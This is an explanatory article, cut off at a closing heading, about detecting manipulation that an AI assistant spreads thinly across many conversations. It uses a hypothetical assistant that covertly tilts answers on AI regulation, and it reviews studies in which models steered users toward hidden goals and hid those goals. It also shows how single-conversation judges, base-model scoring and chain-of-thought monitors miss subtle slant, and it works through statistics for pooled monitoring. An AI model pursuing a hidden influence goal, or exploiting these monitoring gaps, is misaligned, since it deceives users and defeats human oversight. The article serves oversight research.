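# Detecting manipulation that an AI spreads thinly across many users and sessions

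## What is thinly spread manipulation, and could it achieve anything?

Thinly spread manipulation is the pursuit of one hidden goal through many conversations, each of which would pass review on its own. The manipulator could be an AI assistant like ChatGPT, a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) that talks with millions of people at once. It could try to change what people believe by pushing a few of them hard, or by very gently pushing everyone who raises a certain subject. The gentle version is harder to catch, because a reviewer who reads the conversations one at a time may find nothing wrong in any of them.

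Suppose an assistant, which we'll call the deregulating assistant, favours looser regulation of AI. Its makers did not ask it to, and it does not tell its users. Most of its conversations are about recipes and spreadsheets, and in those it behaves like any other assistant. But now and then a user wants a summary of a bill on safety testing, help with a school essay on the European Union's AI Act, or a draft letter to a member of parliament. In those answers, the assistant puts the cost of compliance in the first paragraph and the accidents the rule should prevent in the fourth. Every statement is true, and an assistant without this preference might sometimes have written the same answer.

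### Definitions

Plenty of ordinary advice tilts one way, so a tilt alone does not make advice manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

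The deregulating assistant falls short of rational persuasion because it hides its aim, even though it does not lie or threaten. A user who knew that aim would discount the assistant's emphasis and read the fourth paragraph more carefully. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as covert influence in the service of a hidden objective. A selection of true statements can be manipulative under that definition, and arguably under DeepMind's too.

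An *influence goal* is an outcome in people's beliefs or choices that the model works towards without disclosing it. A *session* is one conversation between a user and the model. The *baseline* is how the model would be expected to behave without an influence goal. The *lean* is the difference between how often the model favours an option and how often it would do so without the goal.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured something close to a lean, though in their study the goal came from a business. They gave 15 language models everyday decisions with two options, such as a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund from an airline, and recorded which option each model recommended without further instruction. Then they added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer never sees, giving the model the objective of getting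 the customer to take the *other* option. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that steered towards that option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. That is a lean of about 40 percentage points, which is too large to count as thin. The deregulating assistant might have a lean of 5 points, favouring the looser side in, say, 55 of 100 conversations about AI rules instead of 50.

A *monitor* is a system, usually including another AI model, that reads conversations and raises alarms. A *single-conversation monitor* judges each conversation on its own. A *pooled monitor* combines evidence from many users and sessions before it judges.

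Monitors miss some manipulation and flag some innocent conversations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain manipulation, a *prevalence* of 1%. If a monitor flags 80 of the 100, its *recall*, the share of real cases that it flags, is 80%. If it also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent conversations, its *false-positive rate* is 5%. Someone then has to read 575 flagged conversations, of which 80 contain manipulation. The monitor's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, is only about 14%, even though its recall and false-positive rate look respectable.

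Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often report the *AUROC*, which is the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

### What it resembles

A propaganda campaign that uses AI is superficially similar. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated one by putting 80 AI agents with a fixed opinion into an online discussion among 200 simulated people. After 50 rounds, opposition to capitalism was 33.2 points higher than without the agents. (The simulated people were also language models, so the figure can't be used to estimate effects on humans.) In such a campaign, somebody outside the model has the goal, and somebody has to run the accounts. The deregulating assistant has no accomplices or accounts, and its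 targets are the users who come to it.

The business in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues is an intermediate case, because the user is the target, as with the deregulating assistant, but a person wrote the goal. A monitor that finds a slant in the conversations may not be able to tell who introduced it, and an investigator would then have to examine the AI's instructions and training.

Unintended bias is harder to distinguish from manipulation. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original human review. The summaries had a more positive framing, though not because of any goal. A model could similarly pick up a bias toward light regulation from the balance of opinion in its training text, and its answers might then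 look just like those of the deregulating assistant.

A model with a goal would likely praise a bill that loosens the rules and raise doubts about one that tightens them, and it need not try to persuade a user who already agrees. A model with only a habit of wording has no reason to be this selective. But a bias can also be consistent, and a clever manipulator can be clumsy on purpose, so selectivity is only a clue that a model has a goal.

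Finally, harm can add up even when the AI has no goal of influencing people. An assistant that flatters everybody a little may leave a whole population slightly too sure of itself. Akbulut and colleagues warn that low-level harm to individuals may add up in this way to large-scale harm to a society. This deserves attention, but it would need a different kind of search, because flattery pushes each user towards what that user already thinks, while an AI with an influence goal would push users with different opinions towards the same view.

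### Why safety arguments need an answer

Before a company releases a model, it may have to argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. One natural argument is that even if the model had bad aims, it could do little to achieve them, because it cannot build a weapon or break into a power grid.

The argument covers only what the model can do with its own skills, but a model that talks to millions of people can also make use of theirs. The deregulating assistant cannot repeal a law, but it could influence the voters and officials who can. If they loosen the rules on testing AI systems, a later and more capable model may face fewer checks, and the current model's inability will have provided less safety than the company assumed. AI systems with misaligned objectives could also sway the judgments of the humans who audit them, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention in passing in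 *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

Changing public opinion is a slow way for a model to achieve anything, and other people are always trying to sway the same opinions. Still, a company that argues its model is safe because it is unable to cause harm should also argue either that the model's influence over people is too small to matter or that somebody would notice it in time.

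### Do hidden goals move people?

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues comes closest to testing small manipulation, because it isolates the effect of a hidden goal. In it, 233 participants took advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on either financial decisions (which fitness tracker to buy) or emotional ones (what to do about a quarrel with a close friend). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

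Some participants had a neutral adviser, while others had one with the hidden objective of persuading them to choose a particular harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people with the manipulative adviser shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, against 12.8% with the neutral one. The gap was also large in the financial scenarios, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 62.3% against 35.8%, and the results section gives 61.4% against 28.3%.

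Sabour and colleagues also gave a third group an adviser with the same hidden objective and a list of established psychological tactics. The tactics did not increase the rates of harmful shifts, which were 59.6% and 41.5%. But in the financial scenarios they made participants more likely to remark on signs of an ulterior motive, with 28.9% doing so, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the objective.

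The much larger DeepMind study supports the same conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in two of the three groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both groups, but told it to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive or invent anything in the other. The control group read cards with arguments for one side.

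When the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two versions moved opinions on policy by similar amounts. Compared with the cards, the odds of switching to the model's side of a policy question (the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not) were 2.10 times as high with the instruction and 1.83 times as high without it. The difference between the two is not statistically significant.

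Most of manipulation's effect seems to come from parts that a reader can't spot, but this varies by domain. On health supplements, the model with the covert goal alone did no better than the cards at switching preferences and worse at strengthening them. On investments it did far better, with odds of switching about three times as high as with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result in one domain is a poor guide to results in another. The deregulating assistant works in only one domain, so results from other domains may not apply to it.

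In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether users would notice advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers. The system assigned each question to a topic, profiled the user from the chat history, picked a matching product and had the language model work it into the reply. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49.15% noticed no advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, but thought the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

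The experiment measured ratings, not purchases, so it does not show that anyone bought the wrong thing. The deregulating assistant's influence is harder to spot than an advertisement, because the only trace is the order of its paragraphs, while an advertisement leaves a brand name that a suspicious reader can find.

### How large are the effects, and how long do they last?

The best evidence on the size of AI's persuasive effect comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared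 with a non-political chat, and the debaters moved it by 8.3. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7.

Nearly all of this wore off. At a follow-up a median of ten months after the policy experiments, the AI's effect on the participants who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

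None of these studies tests a thin push. In all the experiments on persuasion, the AI system argued its case through an entire conversation, and the participants had agreed to sit through it. One can still put the numbers together with a guess about reach and see what comes out. It is simplest to count people who change sides:

*people moved = users × share who raise the subject × share who start on the other side × extra share who switch × strength of the tilt*

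Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week. Suppose the deregulating assistant has 100 million users, 2% of them ask it about AI regulation in a year, and half of those begin on the other side. That leaves a million people. In the DeepMind experiments on policy, 232 of 508 people who began on the other side switched when the model had a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate, against 174 of 553 who read the cards, a difference of 14.2 percentage points. At full strength, the assistant would therefore move 142,000 people.

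But the tilt does not work at full strength. If it has a tenth of the effect of open advocacy, either because every answer pushes a tenth as hard or because only one answer in ten pushes at full strength, the number of people who change sides falls to 14,200. If these changes fade as much as the average shift in opinion did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where about a seventh of the effect remained, about 2,000 are left at the end of the year.

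This would do little to move public opinion. Fourteen thousand people in a hundred million would not show up in any poll. Applied to a thousand officials who begin on the other side, the same rates give 14 changed minds, most of which change back. But the assistant would have two million conversations on one subject in a year. The professional canvassers in one of the experiments had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so the assistant would have as many as about 200 of them combined. The result is also proportional to every factor in the calculation. If 20% of users raise the subject, it is ten times as large. If a vote is close enough, 14,000 people or even 2,000 can decide it.

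The most important guess is the strength of the tilt, and a tenth may be too high. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation, about 37 on average. When they limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims, and its effect dropped by 4.2 points. An answer with two slanted sentences about a safety bill contains very few such claims. The study's participants were also paid and spent a median of 14 minutes on the conversation, whereas an ordinary user skims the summary.

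We should expect smaller effects on political opinions than the large ones in the study by Sabour and colleagues. Their participants chose among hypothetical, unbranded products for an imaginary customer, so they had no prior opinions to defend. People do have opinions about the government, and they hear about it from other sources all week.

The effect could also be larger than these experiments suggest. The comparison group at DeepMind read one-sided cards, so the 14.2 points measure what the model adds to the effect of those cards, and a comparison with neutral reading might have given a larger number. Repetition is the bigger unknown, because no experiment described here followed people through a year of slightly tilted answers. It matters less that an effect fades within months if the same user comes back every week and gets the same slight push. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that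 the real consequences depend on how often people talk with AI, and they point out that exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness does.

Manipulation can also work without persuading anyone. When an official pastes the assistant's draft into a consultation document, the draft's lean goes into the document even if the official's opinion hasn't changed. The calculation leaves out this route, which may be more serious than persuasion for something like the deregulating assistant, because a rule has few authors and many of them are busy.

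### Has any deployed model done this?

The studies described here do not establish that any model has adopted an influence goal of its own, or that one would persistently pursue such a goal a few percentage points at a time. The experiments on hidden goals were not designed to test this, since a researcher supplied the goal in every case, sometimes in the role of a business. They do show that models usually pursue a hidden goal when given one, as 14 of the 15 models tested by Jiang and colleagues did. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any of the instructions, so models do not inevitably comply.

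Finding no manipulation would be weak reassurance in any case. A single reply can reveal strong manipulation, and Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy. But a lean of 5 points would produce many conversations that look like ordinary help, and most of them would have gone the same way even if the AI had not been pursuing a goal.

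## Why does checking one conversation at a time miss it?

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time can miss thinly spread manipulation because a slight lean may leave nothing wrong in the text of any one conversation. Even when the text does contain a trace, manipulation is so rare among all conversations that most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate monitor will be false.

### What can one conversation reveal?

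The deregulating assistant favours the looser side in 55 of 100 conversations about AI rules, and without its goal it would do so in 50. Suppose a monitor always correctly identifies which side an answer favours. An answer that favours looser rules has a 55% chance of appearing if the model has the goal and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so seeing one raises the odds that the model has the goal by a factor of 55/50, or 1.1. A reviewer who put the chance of a hidden goal at 1% before reading the answer should now put it at 1.1%.

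If this monitor flags every answer that favours looser rules, its recall is 55% and its false-positive rate is 50%. Its AUROC is 52.5%, barely better than guessing. No monitor could improve on this using only the side each answer takes, because this one already identifies the side perfectly.

A model's wording might be better evidence of manipulation than the option it recommends, since a model trying to steer someone may write differently from one that happens to prefer the same option. The large experiment by Jiang and colleagues allows a test of this. They first put each decision to a model 20 times and kept it only if at least 80% of the clear answers picked the same option, then made the other option the goal. They therefore knew what each model would have recommended without the goal, which someone monitoring a deployed model usually doesn't know.

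They stated the goal in four ways. One version gave only the objective, one added an order to hide it and write like a neutral, balanced adviser, one presented it as company policy, and one promised the model 100 points for each customer it won over. The customers' messages also disclosed something personal, such as being anxious or short of money, or its opposite. This produced 619,600 replies across 540 scenarios, and two other language models labelled each reply.

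Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors on replies from nine open-source models with openly stated goals. One task was to recognise pushes that exploit what the customer has disclosed. In one example, a customer who had hit their head and felt anxious was advised to sleep it off at home *because* they were so overwhelmed. On test sets in which half of the pushes were exploitative, the best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged 62% at most. The trained detectors did about as well when the models were told to hide their goals, because the wording was still exploitative.

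Another task comes closer to the problem of a hidden goal. Every reply pushed an option, and the detector had to decide from the wording alone whether it came from a model with a goal or from one that had recommended the option unprompted. On the open-source models, AUROC was 95% when the goals were openly stated and 61% when the models were ordered to hide them. With hidden goals, it was 53% on closed models such as GPT and Gemini, which the detector had not seen in training. Two human annotators also struggled with 50 of the hidden-goal replies, and were right 56% and 66% of the time.

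One of the covert replies went to a customer who was short of money and considering a $3,000 package of laser treatments. It reads as a balanced comparison of costs, and towards the end it mentions a financing plan that would lock in the lower price. Either a salesman or an honest assistant might have written it.

Hiding the goal also made the manipulation less frequent. The open-source models pushed the chosen option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and in 26.2% with the covert instruction, so about half of the covert pushes would probably have happened anyway. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to hide the goal by giving only plain facts, the rate was 21.4%, which is 7.5 points above the rate without a goal and not far above the deregulating assistant's lean of 5 points. The detector's AUROC on the plain-facts replies was 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

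Training a detector on a mixture of all four instruction styles raised its AUROC to 84% on covert pushes from the closed models. The improvement depended on including examples with hidden goals. On the open-source models, the AUROC stayed at about 60% when the mixture had no such examples, but rose to 82% when it included two ways of hiding the goal other than the one being tested. So a hidden goal can leave traces in the wording, at least when the AI is given that goal as an instruction.

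It is less clear that this would work on a model that acquired its goal in training, because nobody would have labelled examples of its replies. An auditor could order a model to pursue a guessed goal and train a detector on the results, but a model that is following an order to hide something may write differently from one that simply has a preference. The detector may also have learned to recognise the order itself. The covert replies came from models with instructions about tone, and the replies without a goal came from models with no such instructions. (It was not just one tone, since detectors trained on one way of hiding the goal often recognised others.)

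The experiment probably makes detection look easier than it would be for the deregulating assistant. Jiang and colleagues kept only decisions on which a model had a clear preference, then made it argue for the opposite. Recommending a $150 voucher over a $420 refund takes somewhat strained reasoning. But reasonable writers differ on whether a summary of a safety bill should open with its costs or its benefits, so a model can choose either without such reasoning.

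Users are unlikely to complain about manipulation that these checks miss. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sabour's group in which advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Why do false alarms swamp the real cases?

Manipulation is easier to detect when the text contains something a monitor can recognise. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models do as judges in this easier case. They defined ten categories of hidden intention, including false claims of expertise, invented consensus, emotional pressure, covert product promotion, political slant and "strategic vagueness", which means hedging so heavily that the answer never commits to anything. They then set up two small models to answer 4,000 questions, with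 a hidden intention in about half of the answers. One set-up promoted Mercedes whenever somebody asked about cars.

Each judge was tested both with instructions that named the category of manipulation to look for and with a general instruction to look for manipulation. The general instruction is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know what a model is doing. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 10% when the category was named. With the general instruction, its recall fell to 80% and its false-positive rate rose to 19%.

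These figures come from a test in which half of the answers were manipulative. To see what they imply for real traffic, we need the prevalence. A flagged conversation is either a real case that the monitor caught or an innocent one that it flagged by mistake. The first kind makes up a share of all conversations equal to recall × prevalence, and the second a share equal to false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first divided by the sum of both, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

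*precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))*

If 0.1% of conversations contain manipulation, a million conversations include 1,000 manipulative ones. GPT-4.1, used as the monitor at its better setting, would flag 880 of those, along with 99,900 of the 999,000 innocent conversations. Only 880 of the 100,780 flags would be correct, a precision of about 0.9%. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need nearly 3,400 hours to read them all.

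The same calculation for other judges gives similarly poor results:

| Judge | Recall / false-positive rate, category known | Recall / false-positive rate, category unknown | Precision at 0.1% prevalence, known | Precision at 0.1% prevalence, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% / 10% | 80% / 19% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% / 11% | 73% / 10% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 78% / 10% | 48% / 3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
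| Claude Opus 4 | 93% / 15% | 98% / 66% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 85% / 8% | 60% / 4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

Without a category to look for, Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all the manipulative answers but also flagged two thirds of the innocent ones, while o3 raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the manipulative answers. When Srivastav and colleagues gave judges all ten definitions at once, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the manipulative answers, but its false-positive rate rose to 29%.

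Higher recall hardly helps when cases are this rare. If GPT-4.1 caught every manipulative conversation but still flagged 10% of the innocent ones, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct at 88% recall. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than the judges in the table, but they would need to produce fewer than a hundredth as many false positives.

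A trained detector does somewhat better. One that Jiang and colleagues built to screen for exploitative pushes had a precision of 65% and a recall of 67% on a collection in which 9.1% of replies were such pushes, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. If only 0.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, about 2% of the replies the same detector flagged would be real cases.

Checking only conversations on one subject would make the workload manageable, but the auditor would need to know which subject to check, and the monitor would need to keep the same error rates on a slant far subtler than the ones in the test. For example, an auditor who suspects the deregulating assistant could check only conversations about AI rules. The lean decides the outcome in 5 of every 100 of those, so we can put the prevalence at 5%. A monitor with GPT-4.1's better error rates would then have a precision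 of 32%.

Checking one conversation at a time would almost certainly miss a bill summary whose paragraphs are ordered to favor one side. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the political manipulation when it was told to look for it, but the answers in that category promoted right-extremist views on immigration or left-extremist views on equality. Catching those is little evidence that it would catch the slanted summary.

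Strategic vagueness is a better guide, because an honest assistant might also have hedged. GPT-4.1 missed 23% of these answers and the newer GPT-5.4 missed 53%, even when they knew the category. When they didn't, GPT-4.1 missed 96%, GPT-5.4 missed all but one or two, and o3 missed every one. Srivastav and colleagues consider their whole test a best case for detection, because the manipulation was overt and fitted into a single answer.

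Another response is to check each flag again, but an innocent answer that looks manipulative to a judge the first time will probably look manipulative the second time too. If each check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a second check would raise precision from 0.9% to about 7%, and a third would raise it to about 40%. Rechecking the same text gains less than this because the mistakes are not independent. Other conversations can provide fresh evidence, so a detector this weak can still be useful when a pooled monitor combines its flags.

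A doctor can follow a crude screening test with a more exact one. Here the more exact test would be a human reader, but the annotators in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues did little better than chance on covert pushes. If the manipulation were subtle enough, a team might read all 100,780 flags and still not know which 880 were real.

### Can a base model see what a judge misses?

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, seems to contradict this pessimism by finding a signal in answers that look entirely ordinary. A base model is a language model before its makers train it to act as an assistant. It only predicts how a text is likely to continue, so researchers can use it to measure how probable an answer is after a given introduction.

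Amram gave an assistant model a secret desire to harm the user, together with an instruction to act helpful, harmless and honest because no opportunity had come up. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier who has handed over too much change. A filter removed every answer that hinted at anything wrong. Amram showed each remaining answer to a base model twice, once below a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once below a neutral description, and compared the two probabilities:

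*score = log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)*

A high score means the secretly harmful assistant would be relatively more likely to give that answer. Summed over 30 answers, the scores separated the harmful model from one without secret instructions with an AUROC of 94%. When asked directly which of the two assistants had written the answers, GPT-4.1 reached 48% and the model that had written them reached 36%. A base model from a different family still reached 82%, so the signal doesn't depend on having the base model the suspect model was built from.

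This result challenges the claim that innocent-looking text contains nothing to find. It helps a single-conversation monitor much less, because the 94% comes from pooling 30 answers. On one answer, the AUROC was 62%. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC and a false-positive rate of 10% would catch about 20% of the real cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.2%, lower than that of most judges in the table.

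The method also needs a good guess about what the model is hiding. An auditor who suspected the deregulating assistant of wanting to sell cars might learn very little. Amram tried a generic description of an assistant with "a hidden intention", and it picked out the secretly harmful model just as well as a specific description did. But it also picked out a model that had only been told to love owls and let it show, so it was mostly detecting that a model had special instructions. When the base model had to choose among six candidate descriptions, it was right 56% of the time after thirty answers, compared with 17% for guessing.

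The scores can also overstate the evidence. In the comparison between secret harm and no instructions, a score provided only about a fifth of the evidence it appeared to. Amram could correct for this by prompting the audited model with each hypothesis and scoring the results, but a correction from one pair of hypotheses did not generally work for another. A model that had learned its goal in training might not reproduce its hidden behaviour when prompted this way.

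All the experiments used small models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nearly all of the hidden intentions came from a prompt. Amram mentions an audit by Lamerton and Roger of a model whose narrow secret loyalty came from training. In that audit, methods that could only observe the model's outputs largely failed, including one that used its base model. That case is closer to the deregulating assistant, which has one narrow interest and no secret prompt.

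### Does it help to read the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the deregulating assistant wrote there that it should put the compliance costs first to make the reader doubt the bill, that one conversation would be enough to expose it. Models that aren't manipulating users would rarely write this, so there would be few false alarms. The chain of thought is the most promising extra evidence for a monitor that has to judge each conversation on its own.

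Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the model writing down what influenced it. Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* by adding an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark that one of two airlines had been criticized for how it treated workers. In one version the detail was a casual aside, and in the other the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor built on GPT-5 was told which detail to look for and read the reasoning of seven models.

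When the models were told to hide the influence, the monitor detected it in 60% to 94% of the cases where behaviour shifted, depending on the kind of task. The models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. But when the detail was mentioned only in passing, detection in everyday choices such as booking a flight fell from 62% to 16%, even though the detail still changed 31% to 53% of each model's choices. In their reasoning, the models often attributed the choice to something relevant, like price or convenience. On hard multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers in a set of worked examples were all in the same position, the monitor caught only 5% of the changed answers in six of the seven models.

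An order to hide did not lower detection in every task. For ratings of essays, job applicants and the like, the monitor noticed 57% of the shifts without the order and 68% with it. For programming tasks, it noticed 93% and 94%. When choosing a software library, a model apparently tends to discuss what the user has mentioned, so how much its reasoning reveals depends heavily on the task, and summarising a bill was not one of the tasks tested.

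A developer's well-meant instruction can make a model's bias harder to detect. Duzan and Stickland told the models to base their everyday choices on practical factors rather than background details. The models kept switching their choices almost as often, but detection fell from 16% to 5%. Similarly, if a company tells its assistant to keep to the substance of a bill, the assistant's reasoning could look cleaner while its bias stays the same.

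Detection improved when a model had to work something out before the prompt could influence it. Duzan and Stickland replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, which the model had to connect to tell which airline was at fault. On the everyday choices they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It took chains of 15 steps to make the two strongest models reason in writing, while 6 steps were enough for the others.

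This suggests that monitoring written reasoning is better at catching a model that plans its manipulation than one that has a settled preference. Working out which users are persuadable and how to avoid suspicion takes a lot of reasoning, some of which the model may write down. A model with a settled preference can act on it by putting one paragraph ahead of another, which takes no such planning.

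In these experiments, though, the influence always came from something in the prompt, and the monitor knew what it was. For the deregulating assistant, the influence would come from the model itself. Duzan and Stickland cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models' own values covertly bias their answers. If the deregulating assistant's preference works like that, its reasoning may contain an honest-looking discussion of the bill and no mention of any goal.

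## How many conversations must be pooled before a small lean shows?

A few thousand conversations can reveal a lean of 5 percentage points, and a lean of half a point takes about a hundred times as many. An assistant with millions of users produces that many quickly, so a monitor that pools conversations will rarely run short on a popular subject. But the monitor also needs an estimate of how often the model would favour each side without an influence goal, and pooling more conversations does not reduce any error in that estimate.

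Nobody appears to have tried this on real conversations, and Srivastav and colleagues name audits across many interactions as an open research direction. The sample sizes and limits below therefore come from textbook formulas and assumed rates, not measurements.

### Why weak evidence adds up

On average, the deregulating assistant favours looser rules in 55 of every 100 conversations about AI rules, compared with 50 if it had no lean. But if each answer from a model with no goal is like the toss of a fair coin, its count over 100 conversations will typically be about 5 above or below 50 (the standard deviation), so 5 extra answers could easily be luck.

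Over 10,000 conversations, the lean adds 500 answers, while the standard deviation grows only to 50. Chance pushes some answers one way and some the other, and most of this cancels out, so chance variation grows with the square root of the number of conversations. The lean always pushes the same way and grows with the number itself. If *p* is the baseline share and *n* the number of conversations, then:

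*size of the lean in standard deviations = lean × √n / √(p(1 − p))*

This gives 1 standard deviation for 100 conversations and 10 for 10,000.

Each answer that favours looser rules multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 1.1, and each that favours tighter rules multiplies them by 0.9. If 55 of every 100 answers favour looser rules and 45 favour tighter ones, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.65 per 100 answers. The factor is typically about 150 after 1,000 conversations and about 22,000 after 2,000. A reviewer who initially put the chance of a hidden goal at 1% would typically put it at 60% after 1,000 conversations and above 99% after 2,000.

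### The sample-size formula

Someone planning such a test has to accept two risks. The test may raise an alarm when there is no lean, and it may miss a lean that exists. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lean, which statisticians call 80% power. If the monitor compares the deployed model's conversations with an equal number of baseline conversations, each group needs:

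*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the baseline share and *p₂* is the share with the lean. The two *z* values express the accepted risks in standard deviations. They are 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a test for a lean in one direction only, and 0.842 for 80% power.

Suppose an honest assistant opens with the cost of compliance in 10% of its answers about AI, and the deregulating assistant does so in 10.5%. The squared sum of the *z* values is about 6.18, the bracket is 0.184 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 45,500 conversations. An assistant that has two million conversations a year on the subject would have that many in a little over a week.

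Because the formula divides by the square of the lean, halving the lean quadruples the number of conversations needed. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes only about 1,230 conversations per group, less than six hours of the same traffic.

These numbers assume that the monitor always identifies correctly which side an answer favours. If it is right only 60% of the time, a lean of 5 points looks like a lean of 1 point, and the monitor needs about 31,000 conversations per group. That is 25 times as many, but still only about six days of traffic. A monitor that often misjudges single answers can therefore still detect a small lean across many of them, provided its error rates are the same in both groups.

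### Searching without knowing the subject

An auditor may not know that the model's lean concerns AI rules. The auditor could then test for a lean on 10,000 questions, from tax policy to brands of running shoe. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, this would produce about 500 false alarms even if the model had no goal.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Each question then has a 0.0005% risk, and *z₁* rises from 1.645 to 4.417. To detect the rise from 10% to 10.5%, the monitor needs about 204,000 conversations per group on each question. Testing 10,000 times as many questions takes only about 4.5 times as many conversations on each, because large chance deviations are rare.

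Covering all 10,000 questions is much harder, because it would take about two billion conversations with the deployed model and another two billion for comparison, and hardly anyone asks some of the questions.

An influence goal should push many related answers in the same direction, so a monitor can pool them. If it combined 100 questions about AI rules into one test, it would need only about 455 conversations per group on each question to reach 45,500 per group. But someone has to decide which answers belong together and which side each one favours, and a wrong grouping could cancel out the lean. The formula also assumes the test is run only once. Repeating it every morning increases the chance of a false alarm, unless the monitor uses a test designed for updating after each case.

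### Pooling a detector's flags

The monitor could also pool flags from a general manipulation detector. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, fewer than 1% of flags were correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, even with its better recall of 88% and false-positive rate of 10%.

A pooled monitor can detect manipulation without identifying which conversations were manipulated. If a detector flags 88% of manipulated conversations and 10% of innocent ones, manipulation in 0.1% of conversations raises the overall flag rate from 10% to 10.078% (0.1% × 88% + 99.9% × 10%). When the normal rate is known exactly, the monitor needs about 0.9 million conversations to detect this rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. When the normal rate has to be estimated from an equally large set of innocent conversations, it needs about 1.8 million in each set.

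For a detector with false-positive rate *f*, the number of conversations is roughly:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × f(1 − f) / [prevalence × (recall − f)]²*

This formula ranks detectors differently from a check of single conversations. When not given a category to look for, o3 would also need only about 0.9 million conversations, despite its low recall, because it raised few false alarms. Claude Opus 4, which flagged most of the innocent answers, would need about 14 million.

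The number of conversations needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the prevalence. If 0.01% of conversations were manipulative instead of 0.1%, GPT-4.1 would need about 90 million. The 88% recall is generous because it was measured on overt manipulation. If the detector flagged 12% of thinly manipulative conversations and 10% of innocent ones, it would need about 1.4 billion conversations at a prevalence of 0.1%.

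The flag rate can also easily rise by 0.078 percentage points without any manipulation. If users start asking about more emotional subjects, and this raises the detector's false-positive rate from 10% to 10.1%, the flag rate rises by more than it would have from the manipulation.

### How much influence can stay hidden?

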